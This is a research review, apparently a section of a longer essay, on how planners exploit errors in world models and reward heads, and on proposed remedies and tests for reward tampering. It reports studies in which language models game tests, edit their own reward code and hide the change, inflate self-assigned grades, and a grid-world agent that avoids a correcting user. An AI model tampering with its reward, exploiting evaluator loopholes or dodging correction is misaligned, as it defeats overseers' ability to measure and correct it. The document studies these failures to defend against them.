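*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured how planners exploit errors in world models by comparing two ways to search the same model. Gradient-based planning starts from a random sequence of actions and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most improves the predicted outcome. The cross-entropy method samples many sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again near them. Both methods search for actions that end as close as possible to a goal, measured by the distance between latent states.

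The researchers ran the plans in a simulator and subtracted the predicted distance to the goal from the real one. In a maze task, the difference grew as gradient-based planning continued, because the plans kept improving according to the model but not in the simulator. With the cross-entropy method, the difference stayed close to zero. How readily a planner exploits errors thus depends on how it searches as well as how many plans it compares.

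They then tried two remedies. The first ran the planner's own action sequences in the simulator and trained the model on the actual outcomes. The second, adversarial training, made small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to maximize the model's prediction error, and trained the model on the altered data. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After training on the planner's own rollouts | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
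|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |

Training on the planner's own rollouts helped in one of three tasks. Adversarial training helped in all three and made the predicted outcome vary more smoothly with the actions, so gradient descent had fewer spurious optima to get stuck in. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not fix gradient-based planning.

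Hansen and Wang reach nearly the opposite conclusion about their Dreamer-style model. They found that its errors were concentrated where training data were thin, and they used their warning signals to decide what data to collect next. The agent simulated several trajectories, carried out the one with the strongest warning signals and trained on the result. As few as 50 real trajectories were enough to adapt the model to a new environment. The two findings may describe different problems. A little data can supply the basic information a model lacks in a new environment, but gradient descent can exploit small irregularities even in a model that has been trained well on the task.

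Neither way of collecting data is a good option for tampering. Training on the planner's own rollouts requires someone to carry out the tampering plan, at least in a simulator that includes the reward channel. An agent that seeks out states with strong warning signals would be drawn to the open wall and would record a reward of 1 there.

These planners measured distance to a goal and used no reward head. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested TD-MPC2, which does have a reward head and plans with learned predictions of reward and value. They trained it and four other methods on recordings of expert behaviour, with no further practice. TD-MPC2 succeeded on 12 percent of attempts at the block-pushing task Push-T and 4 percent at a task with a cube. The other methods succeeded on 75 to 94 percent of attempts at Push-T and 62 to 86 percent at the cube task. Maes and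 colleagues suspect that TD-MPC2 chose actions unlike those in the recordings and that its predictions for those actions were wrong. They did not isolate the reward head, so the poor results could come from its dynamics model, its value function or the lack of failures in expert data.

They also found that a world model's average prediction error poorly predicts whether a plan will succeed. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) explain why, using a small grid world in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Only six of the 12 variables that describe the world matter for this task. Two models differed by 1 percent in total error, but one succeeded 97 percent of the time and the other 37 percent, because the first made errors only on the irrelevant variables. When the errors affected relevant variables, planning further ahead made decisions worse.

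Wang and colleagues also found that systematic errors did more damage than random noise. Noise that changes each time the model runs tends to average out over many imagined futures, but a fixed error doesn't. The errors in the 10,000-plan calculation vary from plan to plan, but they are fixed in the sense that a given head makes the same error every time it scores the same state, so running it again doesn't help. The grid-world planner used the true reward and exact values, so these results concern errors in dynamics. They still show that a model can look accurate on average and fail at one rare event. In one network's training data, which came from random play, the agent seldom picked up the key. The network therefore predicted that the agent would not be carrying it, and the agent never succeeded.

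### Several heads and the lowest score

Designers can train several reward heads and have the planner use the lowest score. An accidental overestimate in one head then does no harm unless the others share it. With five heads whose errors are independent, the highest score among the 10,000 tampering plans falls from 1.18 to about 0.34. Averaging the five scores instead lowers it to 0.54.

The protection weakens when the heads share errors, as the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues combined did. The highest score is about 0.74 if all five heads share half of their error variance, and it returns to 1.18 if they share all of it. Heads that read the same latent state also share any errors from the encoder and dynamics model.

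Pessimism also lowers a score only when the heads disagree. If all five heads have learned to predict reward from the register, the lowest score for the shorted wire is still 1.

### A penalty for unfamiliar futures

The planner could also subtract a penalty that grows with a future's unfamiliarity. If $u(s)$ is a measure of how unfamiliar state $s$ is, such as one of Hansen and Wang's warning signals, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, the planner adds up

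$$\hat{r}(s) - \lambda\,u(s)$$

instead of $\hat{r}(s)$. Jenner points out that this asks less of the detector than of the reward head, because the detector only has to recognize that a future is strange and does not have to judge it.

The planner then favours any tampering plan that the detector misses. If the detector catches 99 percent of the 10,000 plans and misses the rest at random, 100 remain, and the best of them has a 5 percent chance of beating honest work. But the misses may not be random. When the agent closes the panel and the latent state no longer shows the wire, every plan of this kind looks familiar to the detector.

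The main objection is that the penalty also discourages good new options. A faster route or a better tool is unfamiliar the first time, so an agent with a strong penalty keeps to old methods. Jenner worries about a more extreme case, in which a powerful agent acts to prevent the world from changing because change would bring unfamiliar states. A weaker penalty reduces this problem but leaves the agent more likely to choose plans whose reward is overestimated.

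### Staying close to known behaviour

Another option is to start from a prior over actions, which says how likely each plan is under some trusted behaviour, and make the agent pay for departing from it. Developers have used such a penalty when training language models against a reward model. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, the best policy chooses each plan with probability

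$$P(\text{plan}) \propto P_0(\text{plan})\,e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$$

where $P_0$ is the prior.

Suppose the honest plan has a prior probability of 0.1 and a score of 1, and $\lambda = 0.1$. A tampering plan with a prior of one in a million and a score of 1.18 is then over 16,000 times less likely than the honest plan. But if the tampering plan scores 2.75, as the linear head from earlier scored a plan that wrote a 10 to the register, it becomes about 400 times more likely than the honest plan. A low prior can offset a moderate overestimate, but not a large enough one.

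A penalty for departing from trusted behaviour also holds back real improvements that the trusted behaviour would rarely make. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested how often a single penalty strength can separate such improvements from reward hacking. In four grid worlds, they compared a cautious reference policy, one that exploited a faulty reward and one trained on the true reward. The penalty depended on how much a policy's visits to states and actions differed from those of the reference. For ten training runs in each world, they checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward first.

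In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty strength worked in any run. In two other worlds, some strength worked in at most 60 percent and 30 percent of runs, respectively, depending on how the researchers measured the difference from the reference policy and derived the policies. In the fourth world, the share ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The honest optimum was often so far from the reference that a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the optimum. A better reference policy would make the penalty more useful, but designers who already have one need the planner less.

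### A loss with a cautious default

If a reward head tends to fall back on a constant for unfamiliar inputs, designers can try to choose that constant. Kang and colleagues did this in their image task, where the constant was −3.5 for naming a class and 0 for abstaining. Suppose the network would predict the full reward of 1 for the right class on a clear photograph, and noise moves this prediction a fraction $w$ of the way to its constant. The prediction is then

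$$(1-w)\cdot 1 + w\cdot(-3.5) = 1 - 4.5w$$

which falls below 0, so that the agent abstains, once $w$ exceeds 0.22. The prediction only has to cover about a fifth of the distance to the constant.

They compared the reward predictor with an ordinary classifier and an ideal policy that could use the unfamiliar images to adjust its confidence. Across four image datasets, all three earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor's lead over the classifier grew, and its shortfall from the ideal policy was small compared with that lead.

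The choice of loss can have a similar effect on a planner. In the earlier example, where nine steps in ten give a reward of −1, squared error made the head fall back on the mean of −0.9, slightly above the −1 for ordinary work. A head trained with absolute error would fall back on the median, which is −1, and the advantage would disappear. But this head would be less accurate about average reward on familiar inputs. In a state where the agent earns a reward of 1 on 40 percent of occasions, it would predict 0 instead of 0.4.

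This remedy relies on the drift, which a planner's search may prevent. The noise or blur in the photographs was not chosen to raise the predicted reward. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a network, the drift did not occur, perhaps because the alterations aligned the inputs with the network's weights. A planner that searches for high scores could alter its imagined states in the same way. The image task also involved one decision at a time, and the researchers left decisions over many steps for future work.

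### Labelled examples of tampering

Designers could avoid relying on generalization by adding examples of tampering, labeled with low rewards, to the training data. People have to supply these labels by hand, because the register would hold 1 despite the tampering.

The linear head with four equal features illustrates the effect of one label. Training gives it the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the designers label the act of shorting the wire with 0, −1 or −10. The table gives the resulting scores for that act and three others that were not in the training data. In the last column, the agent finishes the task and the person presses the button, but no reward arrives because the agent has cut the wire.

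| Label for the shorted wire | Short the wire | Overwrite the register | Fool the person | Finish the task with the wire cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| −10 | −10 | −5 | −4.5 | 11 |

A label of 0 also removes the score for overwriting the register, because the head no longer puts any weight on the wire or the register. It still gives half the full score for fooling the person, which turns on the button feature. A label of −10 makes all three acts unattractive, but it creates a huge overestimate for finishing the task with the wire cut. To fit both the penalty and the ordinary successes, the head has to put a negative weight on a live wire and large positive weights on the task and button. A planner would then cut the wire before finishing its work.

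The main difficulty is therefore coverage, because designers can only label the kinds of tampering they think of, and the planner's search favors the kinds they missed. Harsher labels change scores over a wider range of states, including some that designers didn't want to affect.

### Scoring futures with the current reward function

Some designs change which reward the planner adds up. A standard agent predicts the reward it will receive at each future step, including any change it has made to the reward function by then. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in work on programs that can rewrite their own code, proposed that an agent should judge simulated futures by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues write the two objectives at time $k$ as

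$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ contains the settings of the reward function at that time, and $m$ is the last step. In the first sum, the agent can gain by changing $\Theta_t$. In the second, the settings stay at their present values $\Theta_k$, so a future in which the agent has rewritten the reward program scores no higher for that.

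The agent's later decisions complicate this, because after a change they will follow the new reward function. An agent that takes this into account may protect its present reward function, even from its designers. In one version of the grid world, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects it. An agent that anticipates how the correction would change its later decisions avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its present reward function will always apply doesn't alter it, but passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

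The result for this second agent rests on the assumptions that the reward settings do not directly affect the rest of the world and that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on the settings at that time. For the first agent, the settings must also carry no information about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues expect these conditions to fail in some real installations.

The planner must also be able to run the current reward function on an imagined future, an assumption that matters more for the button example. If the function is a program that checks whether the task is done, it gives the shorted wire a reward of 0, which removes the incentive to short it. But in the example the function is a person at a button, and the planner can't ask that person about thousands of imagined futures. It needs a learned substitute for the person, which has to score unfamiliar states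 just as a reward head does.

A reward function written as a program has the same problem, because it reads observations that the agent can falsify. In the grid world with fake diamonds, the current reward function gives a high score to a view full of them. One remedy is to have the function read the agent's internal beliefs instead of its observations. Everitt and colleagues note that the function must then interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may gain by entering a belief state that the function misreads. Their design removes the incentive to replace the reward function but still depends on the current one scoring strange futures sensibly.

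### Screening new experience

Opryshko and colleagues turned the idea of judging changes by present standards into a practical method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which controls what the agent learns from. MCVL adds a learned reward model to standard algorithms that learn values from stored experience.

When the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, MCVL makes two temporary copies of the agent. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other without it. MCVL then simulates both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's present reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison:

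$$\hat{G} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat{r}(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n\,Q(s_n,a_n)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's prediction for a state and action, and $Q$ is the value function's estimate of the return after step $n$. MCVL stores the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score. Otherwise, it discards the experience and resets the environment.

In the button example, an agent that shorts the wire receives an unexpected 1. A copy of the agent that learns from this experience would short the wire again and neglect its task. If the current reward model gives that behaviour a low score, the agent discards the experience and its estimate stays low. The method preserves the score from before the act, whether that score was good or bad.

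The researchers tested it in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a way to earn unintended reward:

| Task | Source of unintended reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays 5, but using it repeatedly moves the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
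| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay 10 |
| Reacher | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 frames pays 50 |
| Ant | Hard impacts at speed corrupt a sensor and add reward |
| HalfCheetah | Running with the front tip close to the ground corrupts a sensor and adds reward |

MCVL first needed training on experience without any exploits. For the grid worlds, this experience came from versions with the exploit removed, and for the robots, random movement was enough because it almost never triggered the bonus. Over ten training runs per task, the standard algorithms learned the exploits, while MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. Without the initial training, MCVL did no better than the standard algorithm in Box Moving, but 300 steps of it were enough.

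In the most informative comparison, the researchers left out the screening. They froze the reward model after its initial training and let the agent learn from the model's predictions instead of the rewards it received. This agent did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In those five, the reward model scored the exploit low enough without ever having learned from it. But in Absent Supervisor, performance collapsed. Most runs of Ant went well, but in one the policy exploited the frozen model's errors, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. This is the kind of failure that the 10,000-plan calculation describes.

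MCVL's own failures also come from unfamiliar states. When the researchers raised the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, a purely visual change, the reward model's predictions became badly wrong and MCVL caught exploits less consistently. Removing two walls had a similar effect. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only when the researchers gave it a simulation that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. All the main experiments simulated the two policies with the true dynamics. One test, in Box Moving, used a learned dynamics model instead, which worked as well.

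Opryshko and colleagues prove that MCVL rejects any experience that would reduce true return by more than $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in its estimates of a policy's return. If the reward model's largest error is $\epsilon_R$ and the value function's is $\epsilon_Q$, then

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n\,\epsilon_Q$$

With the discount of 0.95 and 30 simulated steps used in most of the grid worlds, the first factor is about 15.7. A reward model that is wrong by 0.8 at the shorted wire could therefore add more than 12 to $\epsilon$, and the guarantee would cover only very large losses. The researchers consider the bound conservative because the same scoring errors affect both policies and many of them cancel.

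Variations on the method provide evidence about two of the other remedies. Discarding every experience with a surprising reward, without comparing policies, also removed useful discoveries and kept the agent from reaching the best performance. Keeping suspect experiences but relabelling them with large negative rewards worked less well than discarding them. The relabelled examples made the temporary copies less likely to learn the exploit, so the comparison no longer showed what a new experience would lead the agent to do. This problem arose when labels were combined with MCVL, so it doesn't show that labels fail when designers use them alone.

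MCVL does not change how the agent chooses actions, and it checks each experience only after it has happened. It therefore does not prevent the first short circuit if the planner currently scores it above the alternatives. In these experiments the simulator could reset after each rejected experience, but outside a simulator, a rewired reward channel stays rewired until someone repairs it.

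## Experiments on unfamiliar rewards and untrained tampering

A direct test would be to train a reward predictor with an intact reward channel, then show it a tampered state and record the score it gives. Published experiments cover only parts of this test. Some measure how reward predictors score unfamiliar surroundings, but with a reward channel that still works. Others show language models tampering with their reward without having been trained to, but they record the models' actions and not the reward the models expected.

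### Reward predictors in new surroundings

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, trained reward predictors in one text-based world and tested them in others. The five worlds were household chores (AlfWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), stacking blocks (BlocksWorld) and text adventures (TextWorld). Each predictor was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and an extra output for the reward. It took the goal and the history of actions and observations as input and estimated progress towards the goal. The true reward rose in equal steps to 1 over each successful expert run and stayed at 0 in runs of random actions.

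If $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards, their measure of error is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A perfect positive correlation gives an error of 0, no correlation gives about 0.71, and a perfect negative correlation gives 1. The table compares each predictor's error in its own world with its errors in the other four.

| Trained on | Error in the same world | Average error in the others | Largest error |
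|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| WebShop | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| TextWorld | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Shen and colleagues report an average increase in error of 138 percent. In worlds they weren't trained on, the predictors had an average error of 0.60, worse than the 0.54 from a rule that ignores all events and assumes progress rises steadily with time. The scores of the predictor trained on shopping had essentially no correlation with the true reward in three of the four unfamiliar worlds.

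These errors don't show whether the scores were too high or too low, because correlation ignores the level and scale of the predictions. If the true rewards over three steps are 0, 0.5 and 1, a predictor that outputs 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02 has an error of 0, and so does one that outputs 10, 15 and 20. A planner comparing this future with another would value it very differently under the two predictors. Also, the tested predictors learned to score the better of two runs higher, whereas a reward head learns to match recorded rewards.

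The same study offers an alternative that needs no reward data. A language model lists the objects in the current situation and their properties, and the program scores how closely they resemble the goal. Its average error across the five worlds was 0.30. Shen and colleagues did not test it on tampering, but in the button example, such a method would probably give the shorted wire a low score because it compares the situation with a finished task rather than forecasting the signal.

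*RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of reward for a simulated robot arm. Two were learned predictors fitted to a hand-designed reward. One took the world model's internal representation as input, much as Dreamer's reward head does, and the other was a small separate network that took camera images. The researchers' method generates a picture of the finished task and rewards frames that resemble it, with a bonus when the world model predicts that the task is done.

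Tang and colleagues plotted each reward over one successful attempt to pick up an object and place it in a container in a new scene. Their own reward worked well, as did one computed from the simulator's physical state. The predictor that read the internal code did worse, and the image network did worst. They say it gave "a meaningless reward" because it had never trained on that scene.

One successful attempt is weak evidence, and it reveals little about whether the predictors would reward a failure, which is the main worry with tampering. It is also unclear how new the scene was. According to the main text, the test scenes included unseen objects, but the supplement describes familiar objects in new combinations, such as a lemon that goes in a bowl instead of on a plate. If the supplement is right, recombining familiar objects was enough to make the image network fail. That failure would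 be closer to the shorted wire case, where each fact is familiar and only the combination is new.

Both studies scored situations that had occurred, whereas a planner scores imagined ones. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) tested value heads, which estimate future success, on a robot's imagined futures. In one comparison, the candidates were the action sequence proposed by the robot's policy and six slightly shifted versions of it. The heads could barely rank the candidates within a decision. All but one of the confidence intervals for the rank correlation included zero, and the exception was a correlation of 0.18 (interval 0.004 to 0.356). A head's ranking could stay the same across random seeds and still be uninformative. Because these candidates differed only slightly, though, a head that cannot rank them might still distinguish a shorted wire from a finished task.

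### A new scene is not a broken channel

The reward channel worked normally in these experiments. When a predictor trained on shopping tasks scores a kitchen task, its inputs change, but progress towards the goal still earns reward. The agent would also receive the same reward its designers want it to pursue, so each prediction has a single right answer.

When the wire is shorted, the delivered reward differs from the score the designers want. A predictor that fails in new scenes could output either number, or something else. Success across many new scenes would show that the predictor had learned a general rule, but not whether the rule follows the task or the register.

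### Language models that tampered without training to do so

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a language model that learns minor ways to game its reward will go on to tamper with the reward itself. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), describes a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In the earliest, the model could gain reward by repeating the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The model trained on these earlier tasks but not in the final setting, which gave it access to a version of its own code, including the program that computed its reward.

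The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in seven of them it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. If that model's true rate were above about 1 in 33,000, the probability of seeing no attempts in that many trials would be less than 5 percent, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

When the researchers retrained the model not to flatter users, tampering became much less common but did not disappear. Training the model to be harmless as well as helpful made no significant difference. Anthropic also lists several ways the experiment was artificial: the training deliberately rewarded dishonesty, the researchers told the model it was in training, and the model could plan in a scratchpad it believed nobody oversaw.

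Readers of the published transcripts objected that the count included harmless cases. The reward program returned −10 whatever the model did, which looked like a bug. In many transcripts the model pointed this out, tried to repair the program and told the user about the change. One reader labelled 25 transcripts and judged that about half showed a bad motive, and that in about a quarter the behavior was clearly bad and hidden from the user. The researchers later added to their paper that the model's reasoning often appears earnest even when it tampers.

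The main finding holds despite this objection. Even a quarter of the 45 cases would be about 1 in 2,900 trials, more than ten times the upper limit for the model trained only to be helpful. But the objection limits what we can infer from the count about predicted reward, because a model may edit a program to fix a bug without expecting any reward for it.

In an experiment published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a language model about errors in the reward models used to train systems like it, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had learned about them from text, so it did not have to discover them by trial and error.

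### Models that learn to predict their evaluator

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, came closer to measuring predicted reward by asking a model whether its evaluator would accept a given solution. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that counted as equal to anything the tests compared it with.

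During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the model the same solutions, including some that exploited the loopholes. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and, if a wrong solution would pass, why. Two other language models graded the answers. The table shows when each ability passed a fixed threshold and when hacking became common. Hacking counts as common once at least a quarter of the model's own solutions are hacks in two consecutive checks.

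| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicts whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explains how a loophole works | 103 |
| Often exploits the loopholes | 164 |

The model began to predict its evaluator long before it hacked often. At about step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the model to a complete set of tests. Hacking fell from 40 percent to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the share of hacks for which the model showed all three abilities stayed near 73 percent. When the researchers restored the faulty tests 80 steps later, hacking became common again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

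This model can predict that a hack will pass without hacking often. A planner with a reward head, by contrast, selects plans by their predicted reward. If the head learned to predict what the evaluator would accept, the planner would exploit loopholes as soon as it found them.

The main difference from the button example is that the loopholes earned reward during training, so the model could draw on experience with similar hacks when it predicted that the tests would accept one. Beigi and colleagues also found that random rewards lowered the measure of all three abilities to about 15 percent, close to its level in honest models. In this experiment, the ability persisted only when the reward followed a consistent rule.

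### When the model sets its own reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade became the reward, so the models controlled their reward directly. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an outside measure of quality set the reward.

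Inflation was worst on one-sentence summaries of news articles. The self-assigned grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Control over the reward therefore explains only about 0.37 of the 0.92, and the rest is overconfidence that occurs without that control. When its own grades set the reward, one model received an average reward of about 0.95 for summaries with a measured quality of about 0.05. With an outside reward and no self-grading, the same model reached a quality of about 0.20.

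Control over reward did not always destroy performance. The other model still answered 75 percent of arithmetic questions correctly while it inflated its grades.

Africa and Ting also prove that tampering can be the best policy. If tampering is always available and always gives a reward of 1, while honest work gives at most $r < 1$ per step, tampering is better by at least $1 - r$. This result is about the reward an agent would actually receive, not the reward a predictor expects before the agent has tried tampering. The experiment doesn't show what a predictor would expect either, because the model could see from every self-graded answer in training what reward a high grade would bring.

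### How strong the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of capabilities and tendencies that could make AI systems hard to control. It rates each study on whether it measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered all aspects of the capability or tendency, and whether its findings would hold in real use.

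In their review, Uuk and colleagues rated reward hacking as "weakly plausible" based on two studies, whose findings include generalization from simple gaming to direct reward tampering. The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability that a system will tamper. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its findings would hold in real use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it sets no upper limit on what newer ones can do. Uuk and colleagues add that they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

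The review and these experiments, like the CoinRun experiment, mostly concern how systems behave. A rate of tampering cannot be converted into a reward head's score. Anthropic's model, which tampered in about 1 trial in 730, generated text according to probabilities shaped by its training and had no separate component that scored imagined futures. Its low rate of tampering therefore does not show that it predicted a low reward for tampering, or any reward at all.

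These models had also been trained on text about computers, tests and reinforcement learning before the experiments began. A reward head trained only on a robot's camera images and rewards lacks this knowledge, so the experiments are weak evidence about that kind of head. They are more relevant to a reward head built on a large pretrained world model, because it might have access to the same knowledge. They make it more plausible that such a head could connect an untried act with reward, but they don't show that regression on ordinary rewards would lead it to do so.

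### A world in which the agent can move its reward

A limited literature search found no experiment that trained a reward head with an untouched channel and then reported its scores for tampered states. The closest evidence is the MCVL experiment with a frozen reward model, where most agents avoided exploits that the model had never trained on. This suggests that the model gave those exploits low scores, but the published results mainly describe the agents' performance.

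*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world that would suit such a test. In one version, the agent collects apples, and two blocks in the same room store its reward. The reward is the distance between the blocks along one axis, positive or negative depending on which block is farther along. After each step, a program writes the new reward by moving one block, called the offset block. The other, called the base block, normally stays still, but the agent can push both.

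If the agent moves the offset block, the reward is wrong until the program next places that block. Moving the base block has a permanent effect, because the program places the offset block relative to the base block's original position. If the agent pushes the base block back by 0.5, every later reward is 0.5 too high. Kumar and colleagues focused on designing this world and left extensive experiments for future work.

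To test a reward head, researchers could train an agent in this world with the blocks out of reach and discard any episode in which something bumped into them. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on 10 percent of steps and 0 on the rest. After training, the researchers would move the base block themselves and record the head's score before training the head on the result.

Researchers can choose how far to move the block, which lets them separate explanations that would give the same score for a shorted wire. The table shows what the head would output under each explanation. The third row shows a linear head that splits credit equally between the task and the register.

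| The score follows | No apple, signal 0.5 | No apple, signal 3 | Apple, signal −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The mean training reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The task and the register equally | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| The delivered signal | 0.5 | 3 | −2 |
| The maximum training reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A delivered signal of exactly 1 would be a poor choice because it equals the maximum training reward. The researchers could also repeat the training with rewards on 50 percent of steps. If the score follows the mean, it should rise from 0.1 to 0.5 in every column.

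### Checks on the result

The tampered scenes would also look unusual, so the test needs equally unusual scenes with an intact channel. For example, the researchers could move another block of the same size and leave the two reward blocks in place. If the score changed equally in both cases, the head would be reacting to the unfamiliar scene. If it changed only when a reward block moved, the head would be using information about the register.

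Researchers should also check whether the latent state represents the displaced block, for example by training a small separate classifier to detect the displacement from that state. They would keep the classifier's examples out of the reward head's training data. If the classifier fails, the latent state may have lost the evidence of displacement, and a low score from the reward head would be uninformative. Researchers should then compare the head's scores for two latent states, one encoded from an image of the displaced block and one that the dynamics model predicts from a proposed push. Any difference would come from the dynamics model, because the same head produced both scores.

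The test needs many random seeds. Suppose one head in 20 would score tampering high enough for a planner to choose it. A sample of 20 heads has a 36 percent chance of including none of these, but with 100 heads the chance is 0.6 percent. The researchers should report every score, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the heads gave a score of 0 and half gave a score of 1.

The same ambiguity can occur within a single head. For example, the reward head in Hansen and Wang's Dreamer-style model has 255 bins, the highest of which represents a reward of about 22,000. A score of 0.5 from such a head could mean it puts nearly all its probability near 0.5, or half on 0 and half on 1. Under the simplicity argument, a head that averages over the task and delivery hypotheses would show the second pattern. Recording all 255 probabilities would distinguish the two patterns.

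Three changes to training would test the competing arguments. If salience matters, larger reward blocks should lead the head to give the register more credit, because they fill more of the camera image. If the program occasionally failed to write a reward after the agent collected an apple, the score should move towards the delivered signal, as it did for the linear head after a forgotten press. The researchers could also vary whether the reward head's errors adjust the dynamics model, which would show whether learning to predict reward changes how the latent state represents the blocks. Hansen and Wang compared training with and without this feedback, but not for tampering.

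Finally, a planner should search over many ways to reach and push the blocks. The researchers would need to report the highest score as well as the average, and check in the simulator whether the highest-scoring push works.

### The same test with a pretrained model

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets that could help show how a pretrained model extrapolates, which a small simulated world would not reveal. In one dataset, each example is a short Python program with a vault that initially contains a diamond. The program may remove the diamond, and three measurements then check whether it is still there, for instance by printing the vault's contents. Some programs remove the diamond and also change how the vault prints, so that the measurements still come out positive.

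The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 percent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone. To detect these false measurements, Roger and colleagues started with models that could already predict measurements accurately, including the false ones. Their detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but could still be improved.

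To test untrained tampering, researchers would instead train a predictor only on the trusted programs and then give it the false reports. A prediction near 1 would match the measurements, and one near 0 would match the diamond's actual state. Half the trusted programs have positive measurements, so a predictor that simply predicted the mean would output 0.5. Unlike the moving blocks, this dataset cannot distinguish a prediction of the delivered signal from a prediction of the maximum, since both are 1.

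The researchers could run the test on a pretrained code model and on a network of the same size with random starting weights. Both would train on the same trusted programs and measurements. If only the pretrained model predicted the false reports, the likely reason would be what it learned about Python in pretraining.
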